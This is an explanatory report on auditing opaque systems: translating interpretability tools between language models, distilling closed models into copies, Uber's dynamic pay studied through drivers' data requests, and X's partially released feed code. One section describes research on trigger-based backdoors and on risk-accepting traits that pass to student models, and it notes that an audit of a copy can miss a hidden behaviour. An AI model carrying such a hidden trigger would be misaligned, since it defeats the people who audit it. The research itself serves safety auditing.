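Two models may hold the same information in different arrangements, so low agreement between their internal measurements does not prove that they work differently. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tried to translate between 11 open models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights.

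One tool was a refusal direction, which researchers find by averaging a model's internal state over harmful requests and subtracting its average over harmless ones. Adding this direction to the internal state makes the model refuse harmless requests.

Armstrong and colleagues transferred this tool from one model to another by giving both models the same prompts and fitting a linear formula that predicts the second model's internal state from the first's. They then used the formula to translate the first model's refusal direction and measured its effect in the second model as a percentage of the effect of that model's own refusal direction.

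| Prompts used to fit the formula | Effect of the translated direction |
|---|---|
| School mathematics problems only | 2% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% |
| The same, plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests | 102% |

Random directions had at most 1% of the effect. A tool for scoring whether an answer is correct also transferred well, at 88% to 98%, once the prompts included similar questions and answers. Findings about one model may therefore apply more widely than direct comparisons suggest, if researchers fit the translation to the right kind of text.

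However, fitting it requires the internal states of both models, so only the company or an inspector with white-box access could do this with a closed model. All 11 models were open, so the study is only indirect evidence that the leading closed models would translate equally well.

It is even riskier to conclude that a closed model lacks a mechanism because an open one lacks it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) discusses a similar problem with the simplified models researchers build to explain a larger model's calculations. Finding no "deception circuits" in the simplified model would not show that the larger one has none, because the two can produce the same output in different ways.

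### Copying a closed model from its answers

Researchers can also train an open model on the closed model's answers, where the company's terms allow it. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. The student has to imitate whole texts, whereas the surrogates that Tan and colleagues fitted to risk scores had to imitate single numbers.

Early copies of closed models were better at style than substance. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained several small models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the copy also used one 81% of the time, almost as often as a second answer from ChatGPT did (83%).

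But the copies had gained hardly any knowledge. On factual questions, a 13-billion-weight Llama model scored 20% before training and 15% after training on varied ChatGPT conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Training on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions raised the score to 27%. Copying ChatGPT's performance on a narrow task was therefore much more realistic than copying its abilities in general.

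Student models trained on a closed model's text can now gain much more ability. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with access only to text from GPT-5.2-chat. For each problem, GPT-5.2-chat compared its own solutions with the student's attempts and wrote a list of criteria. It then scored each attempt against the list, and the training program rewarded the better ones. The student's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 24% to 65%. The student may already have had some of this ability, since the researchers tested it with its long-reasoning mode switched off.

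The training method made a large difference, as the same student reached only 27.5% with an older method, GAD. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced GAD, which trains a second model to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's and rewards the student for answers that the second model mistakes for the teacher's. The paper reported that a 14-billion-weight student became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scoring 52.1 to the teacher's 51.7 on chat questions graded by GPT-4o. But the student had scored 50.0 before training, so the test barely distinguished between the models.

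### A good copy need not be a faithful one

Most of these results measure how well the student performs, rather than its fidelity to the teacher. A teacher and a student could each answer 80% of questions correctly but miss entirely different ones, in which case one would be right and the other wrong on 40% of the questions.

A student can improve while becoming less like its teacher. Hong and colleagues also used an open teacher, whose probabilities they could see, and found that it assigned lower probabilities to the student's text as the student solved more problems. In the study by Chi and colleagues, a student trained by simple imitation shared more phrases with GPT-5-Chat than the GAD student did, but got lower grades.

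Reasoning is especially hard to copy because many closed models hide it. *RECAST* (2026) describes a query for which a model generated 9,949 tokens but returned only a final answer. Researchers can instead have another model read the question and answer and write reasoning that could connect them, which can work well as training material. In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), student models trained on invented reasoning for GPT-5.6-Luna's answers scored 8.9 points higher on a school mathematics test than those trained on the answers alone. But nobody had seen GPT-5.6-Luna's real reasoning, so the students' reasoning is not evidence of how GPT-5.6-Luna solves problems.

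A model trained on another model's actions may still work differently. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a coding agent trained on records of Claude's work. The agent used every type of action that Claude used, but shared only about a fifth of its patterns of tool use, whether or not the agent completed the task.

### What hidden traits a copy inherits

A copy would be most useful to auditors if it inherited the original's undesirable traits. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether copies do. They trained two teacher models from Qwen3-32B, one to accept risks to people in pursuit of a goal and the other to avoid such risks. Both teachers then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, none of which asked for anything harmful, and the researchers trained student models on only the correct answers.

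The researchers then gave the students workplace scenarios in which reaching a goal would put people at risk.

| Model | Avoided harm, risk-avoiding version | Avoided harm, risk-accepting version |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, Qwen3-32B | 56% | 25% |
| Student, Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 31% |
| Student, Granite-4.1-8B | 52% | 28% |

The students had picked up their teachers' attitudes from answers that had nothing to do with safety. About 2% of the tokens, those where the two teachers would have continued the text differently, accounted for a substantial part of the effect. But the effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and in that case one student showed little difference. Tests of whether the students refused harmful requests showed no consistent pattern.

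Tang and Yen could identify the teacher's influence because they trained the same student on several versions of the teacher. An auditor with a single copy of a closed model would not know whether a harmful tendency in the copy came from the closed model or from the open model that the copy started as. Training the same open model on answers from another teacher would help distinguish between these explanations.

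A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teacher models to refuse any request containing a secret combination of common words. The teachers refused 99% to 100% of such requests. Student models trained on the teachers' ordinary written answers refused at most 3%, because the training texts contained almost no sign of the backdoor. Students trained to match the teachers' full probabilities on the same kind of prompts refused between 19% and 85.5%, but closed models don't provide those probabilities.

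Other traits did pass through written answers. Mansurov and colleagues trained teacher models on questions from a science benchmark, and student models trained only on the teachers' answers to unrelated prompts improved on that benchmark by an average of 4.8 percentage points. A copy can therefore acquire some of a teacher's hidden knowledge and still miss a dangerous behaviour that depends on a trigger, so an audit that finds nothing wrong with the copy does not show that the original is safe.

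If a copy shows a problem, the auditor can use it to find inputs that might cause the same problem in the original, then test them there without needing the original's weights. The auditor has to do this while the original is still available. Michaelov and colleagues note that companies often withdraw old models, including two versions of GPT-3.5 that researchers had compared in 2023. A copy would remain after such a withdrawal, but nobody could then measure how closely it matches the original on new questions.

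## Uber's pay algorithm audited from drivers' own data

Outsiders can't query Uber's pay system, as they can a closed language model, to see what it would offer a particular driver for a particular trip, and none is known to have its code. But drivers in Britain and the EU have a legal right to a copy of the data Uber holds about them. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, pooled such data from 258 British drivers to see what had happened to their pay.

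When Uber started in Britain, fares depended on the distance and duration of a trip, and Uber kept a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it announced dynamic pricing in London, and drivers' accounts suggest that it had reached the whole country by the summer. An algorithm now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for every trip, based on place, time, the chance that either person will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Drivers no longer see what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

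### From data requests to a shared dataset

This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the researchers who audited TikTok also used. Binns and colleagues know of only one earlier large audit based on such requests, OpenSCHUFA, which looked for biases in a German credit score.

Worker Info Exchange (WIE), a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, made the requests on behalf of drivers who had authorised it. Getting an answer from a platform often takes complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. A typical response from Uber contained 40 to 45 files, about 35 of them tables from different parts of its systems.

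The researchers wrote a program that ran on a laptop in WIE's office, where it cleaned and joined these tables. It removed names and email addresses and replaced each driver's ID with a code that only WIE or the driver could trace back. The pooled records, which WIE received between October 2023 and December 2024, cover more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024.

Drivers helped decide what to measure during the two-year project. At a workshop, 15 of them discussed early charts of their data. One driver had asked a passenger what she paid and learned it was £64, of which he received £32. Others suspected that the app offered them less work after they turned jobs down, so the researchers added acceptance rates to their analysis.

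### One trip, five measures

Uber's files do not link payments to trips, so the researchers matched them by time. They also had to choose what counts as working time. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. A British employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend waiting for jobs with the app on, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2021.

Suppose a driver waits 15 minutes for a job, drives 5 minutes to the passenger and carries them for 20 minutes. The fare is £20, and the driver gets £13.

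| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's share of the fare | (£20 − £13) / £20 | 35% |
| Hourly pay, without waiting time | £13 / 25 minutes | £31.20 |
| Hourly pay, with waiting time | £13 / 40 minutes | £19.50 |
| Share of time spent waiting | 15 / 40 minutes | 37.5% |
| Uber's surplus per hour on a trip | £7 / 20 minutes | £21 |

Under the old 25% commission, the driver would have received £15 of the same fare. The study calculated hourly pay for each week by taking everything Uber paid a driver, subtracting Uber's charges, and dividing by the hours worked. It did not subtract fuel, insurance or other running costs.

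### Lower hourly pay and longer waits

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay with waiting time, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay without waiting time, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, average | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's surplus per hour on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

Counting waiting time, drivers' hourly pay was 14% lower in the year after dynamic pricing than in the year before. Counting only time on jobs, it was 3% lower. Dividing pay per hour including waiting by pay per hour on jobs gives the approximate share of their time that drivers spent on jobs, which fell from 60% to 53%. Most of the fall in hourly pay therefore came from longer waits between jobs. The 3% fall depends partly on the inflation measure, because the study used the retail price index, which usually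 rises faster than the consumer price index.

Binns and colleagues report that drivers' waiting time has risen by more than an hour a week since 2022, but their pay figures imply a larger increase. For a driver with five hours of jobs a day, waiting would have risen from about 3.3 to 4.4 hours a day. The paper's chart shows hours per day, so the weekly figure may have been meant as a daily one. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting than carrying passengers.

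The longer waits may have a cause other than the pay algorithm. Drivers at the workshop blamed a recruitment drive, and one spoke of 10,000 new drivers. Uber does not pay for waiting time, so having too many drivers on the road costs the company little.

### Has Uber's share gone up?

Uber says its share of fares has remained stable, and the study's average supports this. But the median share rose because the split now varies from trip to trip. Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips and paid the driver more than the passenger had paid on others.

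An average of percentages can also hide a change in who gets the money, because it gives a cheap trip the same weight as an expensive one. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it has kept £17 of £50, or 34%. Binns and colleagues found that Uber took a larger percentage when the fare per minute was higher, and that drivers earned less per minute on those trips. Uber's share of total fares was therefore probably above 25%, though the study does not report that figure.

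The 38% rise in Uber's surplus is less impressive than it looks. The earlier period, January 2020 to February 2022, includes the pandemic, and the later one runs from March 2023 to October 2024. British retail prices rose by roughly a quarter between the two periods, and the paper does not mention adjusting the amounts for inflation. If they are unadjusted, inflation accounts for most of the increase.

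Since December 2024, Uber has shown drivers its average share for each week, but it first subtracts passengers' discounts and certain fees from that share. In the example above, a £4 discount would reduce Uber's share from £7 to £3. The study used the full fare, on the grounds that this is what Uber thinks the trip is worth. The app's percentage could therefore differ from the study's even if both are correct.

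### Winners and losers among the drivers

For 114 drivers, the researchers had records for both the year before and the year after the change. Hourly pay, including waiting time, fell for 93 of them and rose for 21. The average for the 114 fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The researchers describe this as a larger fall than the one for all drivers, although the drop of £1.45 is less than half the £3.14 drop for all drivers. The most likely explanation is that the figures for the 114 are not adjusted for inflation, in which case their real loss was greater.

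The study also concludes that inequality between drivers increased. It shows that the group of 93 drivers and the group of 21 had similar hourly pay before dynamic pricing and different pay afterwards. However, the researchers had sorted the drivers by whether their pay went up or down, which would produce a gap around any date. A better test would compare the spread of hourly pay among the same drivers in each year.

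### Who volunteered

Britain has about 100,000 Uber drivers, and the 258 in the study had all signed up with an organisation that campaigns against Uber's pay practices. Binns and colleagues compared their sample with other data to see how unusual it was. The volunteers were 96% men, and 58% were under 40. In a 2019 study with access to Uber's own records, 52% of drivers were under 40. London's transport regulator reports that only 32% of all private-hire drivers are under 40, but many of them don't work for Uber.

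Self-selection is a bigger concern than age or gender, since drivers of the same age can have very different experiences of Uber. WIE received the data after dynamic pricing had started, and drivers whose pay had fallen had more reason to take part. If only half of all drivers had lost pay, those drivers would have had to be 4.4 times as likely as the others to join the sample for it to split 93 to 21. That would be a strong bias, so most drivers probably did lose pay, but 82% is not a reliable estimate for the whole country.

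Which drivers contributed data matters much less for some findings about individual trips. Data from even an unrepresentative group can prove that Uber sometimes keeps more than half of a fare.

### What else changed in 2023

Binns and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay and waiting time, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time. Dynamic pricing reached London first, so researchers could in principle compare London drivers with those in cities still using the old system. But Uber did not announce when each region would switch, and most drivers in the sample worked in London.

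The "before" period is also uncertain. From February 2022 until dynamic pricing began a year later, the fare column in Uber's files no longer contained the passenger's fare, so the study has no data on Uber's share for that year. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a web page recruiting drivers for a lawsuit, dates variable commissions in the UK to 2022 and fares fixed in advance to 2020. If these dates are right, the study compared a partly dynamic system with a fully dynamic one and may have missed some of the effect.

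The evidence that pay became less predictable is weaker still. The researchers trained linear regressions on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another, from more than 60 variables such as distance and time of day. They measured success with a version of R² that can be negative:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors / sum of squared differences from the average).

A negative value means that the model did worse than guessing the average pay for every trip.

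| Trips used for training | R² for pay in 2023 | R² for pay in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 2017 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 2018 | −9.89 | 0.63 |
| 2019 | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| 2020 | −5.63 | 0.71 |
| 2021 | −20.14 | 0.43 |
| 2022 | −54.02 | −0.22 |
| 2023 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Binns and colleagues take the very low values as a sign that dynamic pricing made drivers' experience less useful. Yet the model trained on 2017 trips predicted pay well in both 2023 and 2024, which is hard to explain if dynamic pricing had overturned the old patterns. An R² of −54 means squared errors 55 times as large as those from guessing the average. Errors that large seem more likely to come from an unstable model, or a data column whose meaning changed, than from a change in how Uber pays. Pay was also equally predictable within 2022 and within 2023, with an R² of 0.86 for each year.

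### Uber's reply and the lawsuit

Uber told the trade publication TaxiPoint, "We do not recognise the figures in this report," and added that its UK drivers had earned over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier (*Uber rejects University of Oxford study*, 2025). Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls, if more people drive or drive for longer. WIE estimated that UK drivers had lost $1.6 billion in a year, assuming that Uber's commission had risen from 20% to 30%, as WIE said it had worldwide. The Oxford study found no such increase in Britain.

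In November 2025, WIE's international arm demanded that Uber stop using dynamic pay, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025). On 2 September 2026, it sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, WIE International argues that Uber breaks the GDPR by setting pay and allocating trips without human involvement, and objects to Uber's use of drivers' data to train its algorithms. Uber "categorically" rejects the allegations and says that drivers are free to refuse any trip, according to Noovo Info's *Uber visé par une action collective de chauffeurs à échelle européenne* (2026). No ruling seems to have been reported yet.

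The lawsuit relies on a new analysis that WIE commissioned from the consultancy Oxera, using data from access requests. In the British data, 66.7% of drivers had lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year. In the Dutch data, 48% had lost an average of €7,508. Richardson (2026) reports in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* that the affected drivers' real hourly pay fell by £3.44 in the UK and €7.15 in the Netherlands.

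These averages cover only the drivers who lost money, so they do not show the net effect on all drivers. In the Dutch data, slightly more than half of the drivers lost no money. The summons refers only to drivers in the datasets, but news reports have applied the percentages to all drivers in each country. The claimants also have a financial interest in a high estimate, and Litigation Finance Insider reports that the investment firm Innsworth Capital is funding the case.

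Drivers' data also played a part in a separate case about Uber's decisions to deactivate their accounts. According to the French regulator CNIL's announcement *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million in August 2026 for automated decisions about drivers, after a complaint on behalf of more than 170 of them. The Swiss association PersonalData.IO, which helps people retrieve their data, says its research revealed the automation. The fine does not establish that dynamic pay is unlawful, and Uber plans to appeal it.

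### Questions that would need a replica

The drivers' records show what these drivers earned, how long they waited and, for many trips, what the passenger paid. A replica would not make these facts more certain. But the records do not show how the algorithm arrived at each amount. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, relies on the study in a 2026 report and describes dynamic pay as continually testing what rates workers will accept. The study did not test this claim, though it may be true, since Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was targeting trips at drivers according to their preferences and behaviour.

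Drivers whose hourly pay held up tended to accept a somewhat larger share of the jobs they were offered. The algorithm may reward drivers for accepting jobs, or some drivers may accept more because they get better offers. With a replica, researchers could test the first explanation by offering the same trip to two invented drivers who differ only in their acceptance rate. They could also fit a surrogate to the existing records, but it would lack any input that Uber left out of the files.

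Courts have struggled to get Uber to explain its algorithms. WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* (2023) reports that the company failed to comply with an order to explain the automated dismissal of two drivers. Binns and colleagues argue that platforms should have to publish more data, and point to the access EU law gives researchers as one model.

Researchers could already replicate Uber's original pay rule, which used fixed rates for time and distance and a fixed commission. Applying it to trips after 2023 would show how much each driver would have earned for the same work, separately from any change in waiting time. Researchers would still have to assume that passengers would have booked the same trips at the old prices.

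## X's recommendation code: what a partial release lets outsiders check

Researchers who study Uber have drivers' pay records but no code, whereas the social network X, formerly Twitter, has published a large part of the code that builds "For You", the feed users see by default. X also has a "Following" feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Outsiders can compare the two feeds to see what the algorithm promotes, and read the code to look for the reasons.

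### How one reply reaches the feed

When a user opens "For You", X's software gathers about 1,700 posts, ranks them, filters some out and mixes the rest with advertisements and other items. Bekavac and Mayer traced these stages in the code X released in September 2025. Their example is a reply by a user who pays for X's blue checkmark, shown to a viewer who does not follow that user.

The software first has to find the reply. For posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, it can search about 35 sources, which rely on models of users' interests and interactions. The software drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old, a duplicate, or something the viewer has already seen.

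The software then attaches information to the reply, including the author's checkmark and a score for how well the reply matches the viewer's interests. It can also attach labels from Grok, X's own language model. Next, a ranking model called Navi estimates 15 probabilities, such as the chance that the viewer will like the reply, answer it or repost it. The software combines them into a score:

score = m × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅),

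where each p is a probability, each w is the weight that X gives to that kind of response, and m is a multiplier. By default, the code multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, so m is 0.5625.

After ranking, four optional filters can remove the reply if Grok has labelled it as gore, adult content, spam or violence. If it gets through, the software puts it into the feed along with about twenty other kinds of item, such as advertisements and suggested accounts.

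The weights can change the order of the posts. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 4% and 1%. If likes and replies count equally, A scores 0.105 and B scores 0.05. But documentation from 2023 gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. With those weights, A scores 0.235 and B scores 0.31, so B comes first.

The September 2025 code has 30 settings for such weights, and all of them are zero by default. If X used those values, every post would get the same score, so the company must set other values when the system runs.

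### What the company has released

| Date | Contents |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the code for the feed, without the trained models or their data |
| July 2023 | An update of this code |
| September 2025 | A second update, which added 65,319 lines, including the code that uses Grok |
| January 2026 | A rewritten system in a separate repository |
| May 2026 | A version of the new system that outsiders can run |
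| August 2026 | The ranking weights, filters and model settings |

When the first release came out, X's owner, Elon Musk, said it would let anyone work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. He also said the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours and the public code would reflect substantial improvements. The company then made only two substantial updates to the public code. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that the published table of weights had changed once soon after the first release, so even correct numbers can go out of date quickly.

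In July 2026, Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that it matches the running system, according to *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (TechNews, 2026). *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) points out that earlier offers of transparency fell short.

Even so, the August release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The release includes the weights, as the French benefits agency's release did in January. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said that outsiders can run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker.

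Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of the August code yet. Bekavac and Mayer's audit appeared in November 2026 but covers the September 2025 version. They explain that they started work before the newer code came out and that X's help pages still refer to the older repository. According to Social Media Today, Musk said in January 2026 that the feed had been "purely AI" since November 2025. If that is right, X may have replaced much of the audited system about two months after publishing it. The audit is therefore better evidence of what a partial release lets outsiders check than of how the feed works today.

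### Tracing the feed backwards

Reading all 615,000 lines of code from beginning to end is hardly practical, especially as they are spread over dozens of services. Bekavac and Mayer first listed the parts that X had publicly described as active or new, such as Grok and the paid checkmark. They then started where the software assembles the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code or data that produced it. They stopped when they found the origin or reached something X had not released.

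At each step they checked whether the feed's current code reaches the part in question. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help locate definitions and follow references between files, and verified the results themselves. They sorted the parts into four classes.

| Class | What outsiders can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The steps and the numbers they use | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
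| II: parameter-dependent | The steps, but not the values X uses | The multiplier for posts by accounts the viewer doesn't follow, 0.75 by default |
| III: interface only | A request to another system and the kind of answer it returns | The part that attaches Grok's labels to a post |
| IV: opaque | Only a name | A table of "evergreen" posts, which get additional routes into the selection process |

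The reputation formula starts from PageRank, a measure of how central an account is in the network of who follows whom. If r is an account's PageRank, then

reputation = 130 + 5.21 × ln(r),

rounded to a whole number and kept between 0 and 100. Making r ten times as large therefore adds about 12 points. A further step penalises accounts that follow many more people than follow them. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but it reveals little about the feed. The reputation score now affects the feed only as an input to the ranking model, and outsiders cannot see how much the model relies on it.

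### Thirteen dead ends

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where running code depends on something missing from the release. Ten are in the two classes that are hardest to inspect. These ten include Navi and an alternative ranking model, the definitions of Grok's labels, the choice of evergreen posts, and the whole product behind a row of videos in the feed. The other three concern settings, including the ranking weights and the switches that turn on Grok and other features.

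The number 13 depends on how one counts, since all 30 ranking weights count as one dead end and the switches for four different features count as another. The total matters less than which decisions the missing parts control. Outsiders can fully check the rule that excludes posts older than 48 hours, but not the filters based on a post's content, because those depend on Grok's labels. They can also see that the software ranks posts by expected reactions, but not which reactions count most.

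The release also contains code from 2023 that the feed no longer uses. This code refers to 36 settings that are all defined in the July 2023 version but not in the 2025 version. The references remain because X rebuilt the feed without deleting all the old parts, so the missing definitions aren't further gaps in the live system.

Some of the old code filters out posts from "competitor" accounts and links to competitors' sites. An auditor who did not check whether the feed still uses this code could have reported that X was still suppressing its rivals. People misread the code in a similar way in 2023. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, Sol Messing's analysis of the first release, describes accounts that claimed to have found the ranking parameters but had found the ones for retrieving posts.

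### Does the blue checkmark still buy reach?

The checkmark used to mean that Twitter had confirmed an account as authentic and notable, but X now sells it as part of a subscription. By default, the 2023 code multiplied the score of a paying author's post by 4 for viewers who followed the author and by 2 for other viewers. A paying stranger's post could therefore outrank an otherwise similar post that Twitter's model had scored almost twice as high for engagement.

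The 2025 code that builds the feed no longer contains these multipliers, but the checkmark is still an input to Navi. The model could have learned to score paying authors' posts higher, score them lower or ignore the checkmark. X could find out which by scoring the same posts with and without the checkmark. An outsider with a faithful replica of Navi could do the same, but the 2025 release doesn't include the model.

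### What Grok adds to the hidden part

The 2025 code can attach 13 pieces of information from Grok to each post. These include labels for gore, adult content, spam, violence and low quality, as well as a "slop score". The release does not define "spam", "low quality" or "slop", and it omits Grok's instructions and the model. Outsiders can see that the software removes posts labeled as spam if the filter is on, but they cannot check whether Grok wrongly gives that label to some kinds of speaker more than others. The Grok layer is off by default, so outsiders cannot tell from the code whether X used it.

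The most sensitive label is a post's political leaning, with values including left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses it only for statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no released filter or ranking step that uses it. But the software can log how many posts of each leaning it showed a viewer, along with the viewer's user ID. This logging is also off by default, and the release doesn't show whether X turned it on or what other services did with the records.

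The 2023 release included code for training a conventional classifier of abusive posts, with eight named labels but without the trained weights. With the weights, researchers could have run the classifier and got the same answer each time. Grok may label the same post differently on different runs. X stores the first label, and that label determines what happens to the post even if an auditor's run produces a different one. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that auditors need the stored labels as well as the prompts. With both, they could at least measure how often a second run gives a different result.

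The system released in January 2026 depends even more on machine learning. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes X as saying it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most fixed rules. A model now ranks posts using records of what each user has liked, replied to and shared. X's accompanying notes (2026) describe it as "Grok-based" because it adapts the design of Grok-1, an earlier language model. Outsiders can learn much less from such a system's code alone, because the model's behaviour depends on its trained weights.

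### Testing the feed with AI-run accounts

Researchers can measure what the feed shows without any of this code. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that ran 1,120 test accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the US presidential election. The researchers wrote 14 descriptions of American users, with details such as age, education and political views, and gave each description to 80 accounts. The language model GPT-4o read every post and decided whether the person described would like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each account was scheduled for eight sessions a day of about ten minutes each, half in each of X's two feeds. The accounts recorded more than 200,000 post views.

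For each kind of post, the researchers calculated

amplification = (share of posts in "For You" / share of posts in "Following" − 1) × 100%.

If 10% of the posts in "Following" and 12% in "For You" lean right, right-leaning posts are amplified by 20%. The researchers found that "For You" amplified toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts. It amplified right-leaning posts for both left- and right-leaning accounts, and showed right-leaning accounts fewer left-leaning posts than "Following" did.

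This comparison does not isolate the ranking model's effect, because "For You" also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The extra right-leaning posts could come from the 35 sources that find posts from unfollowed accounts, from the ranking model, or from the filters. X also influenced the comparison feed, since the test accounts chose whom to follow from X's suggestions.

Letting a language model choose the actions is probably more realistic than scripting them, but GPT-4o may exaggerate how a conservative, for example, would behave. The prompts also told it to act at least once every five posts, and real users may react less often.

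The researchers also tested whether X treats people differently by age, gender or location. They gave some accounts a different birth date, a name of another gender or an IP address in another location, but left GPT-4o's instructions unchanged. On average, these changes made little difference. Individual user descriptions showed about twice as many statistically significant effects as chance would produce, so about half of those effects are probably false alarms.

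### Experiments and feeds from real users

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured the feed's effect on people. In the summer of 2023, they paid active X users in the United States to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the experiment.

| Result at the end | Stayed on "Following" | Switched to "For You" | Stayed on "For You" | Switched to "Following" |
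|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched to "For You" became somewhat more conservative on current issues, but their party loyalty and their hostility to the other party did not change significantly. Switching away from "For You" had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through the algorithm. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the size of the study suggests, because only 1,206 participants had used "Following" at the start and the researchers had lists of followed accounts for just 556 of them.

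Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts. Their participants used X only months after the company first released its code, so the 2023 code may help explain this result. If conservative activists were more likely than other users to pay for a checkmark, the code's multipliers of 4 and 2 for paying accounts could have caused part of the effect. Researchers could test this by comparing how often participants saw posts by paying and non-paying conservative accounts with similar audiences.

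A third study used the feeds of 715 X users who answered a questionnaire about their values. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that "For You" was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to the emphasis on engagement, especially replies, because people often reply when they are angry. Replies had a weight of 27 in 2023, which fits this explanation, and the weights in the August 2026 release should let outsiders check whether replies are still weighted so heavily.

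### What the code and the tests can each answer

| Question | September 2025 code | Tests from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Does ranking exclude old posts? | Yes, after 48 hours | Can find a likely limit, but not rule out exceptions |
| Can the software record the political leaning of what each viewer sees? | Yes, though the logging is off by default | Cannot tell |
| Does the paid checkmark raise a post's rank? | The ranking model uses it, with unknown effect | Can estimate the effect by comparing similar posts |
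| Does "For You" show more right-leaning posts than "Following"? | Cannot tell | Yes, for the test accounts in November 2024 |
| Does the feed change users' opinions? | Cannot tell | Yes, for users who switched to "For You" in 2023 |

Auditors can use the code to decide what to test. For example, it shows that posts from accounts a user doesn't follow come through separate sources, so auditors can analyse those posts separately. If right-leaning posts are over-represented only in that group, the cause is probably in how X finds or ranks those posts. If posts from followed accounts show the same pattern, the ranking model or the filters are more likely causes.

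Outside tests could also help determine whether X runs the code it publishes, which reading the code cannot show. Volunteers could record their feeds, and researchers could run the published ranker on the same posts and compare the two orders. If they matched closely, the published ranker would probably be a good replica for those users on those dates. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because X might be running different code or the researchers might lack some of the inputs, such as a user's full history.

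Since August, X has let users who have posted at least ten times in the past month download a file that lists any labels X applied to their account or posts. Researchers could pool these files, as Worker Info Exchange did with Uber drivers' data, to see which kinds of accounts get which labels. But the files come from X, so they can't prove that the company applied no other labels.

No outside reviewer seems to have confirmed yet that the public code matches the running system, as Musk promised in July. Bekavac and Mayer offer their list of dead ends as a basis for requests under the EU's Digital Services Act, so that filling the gaps does not depend on voluntary releases. For each dead end, they specify what X would have to provide, such as the ranking weights in use or the process that selects evergreen posts.

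## Access, law and secrecy: what regulators can do with outside evidence

Auditors usually want more access than companies are willing to give. Bekavac and Mayer, for example, listed what X would have to hand over before outsiders could check its feed. But auditors also need enough queries to measure a system's behaviour and enough computing power to analyse the answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how well having more of one of these can make up for having less of another.

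### When more queries can replace access

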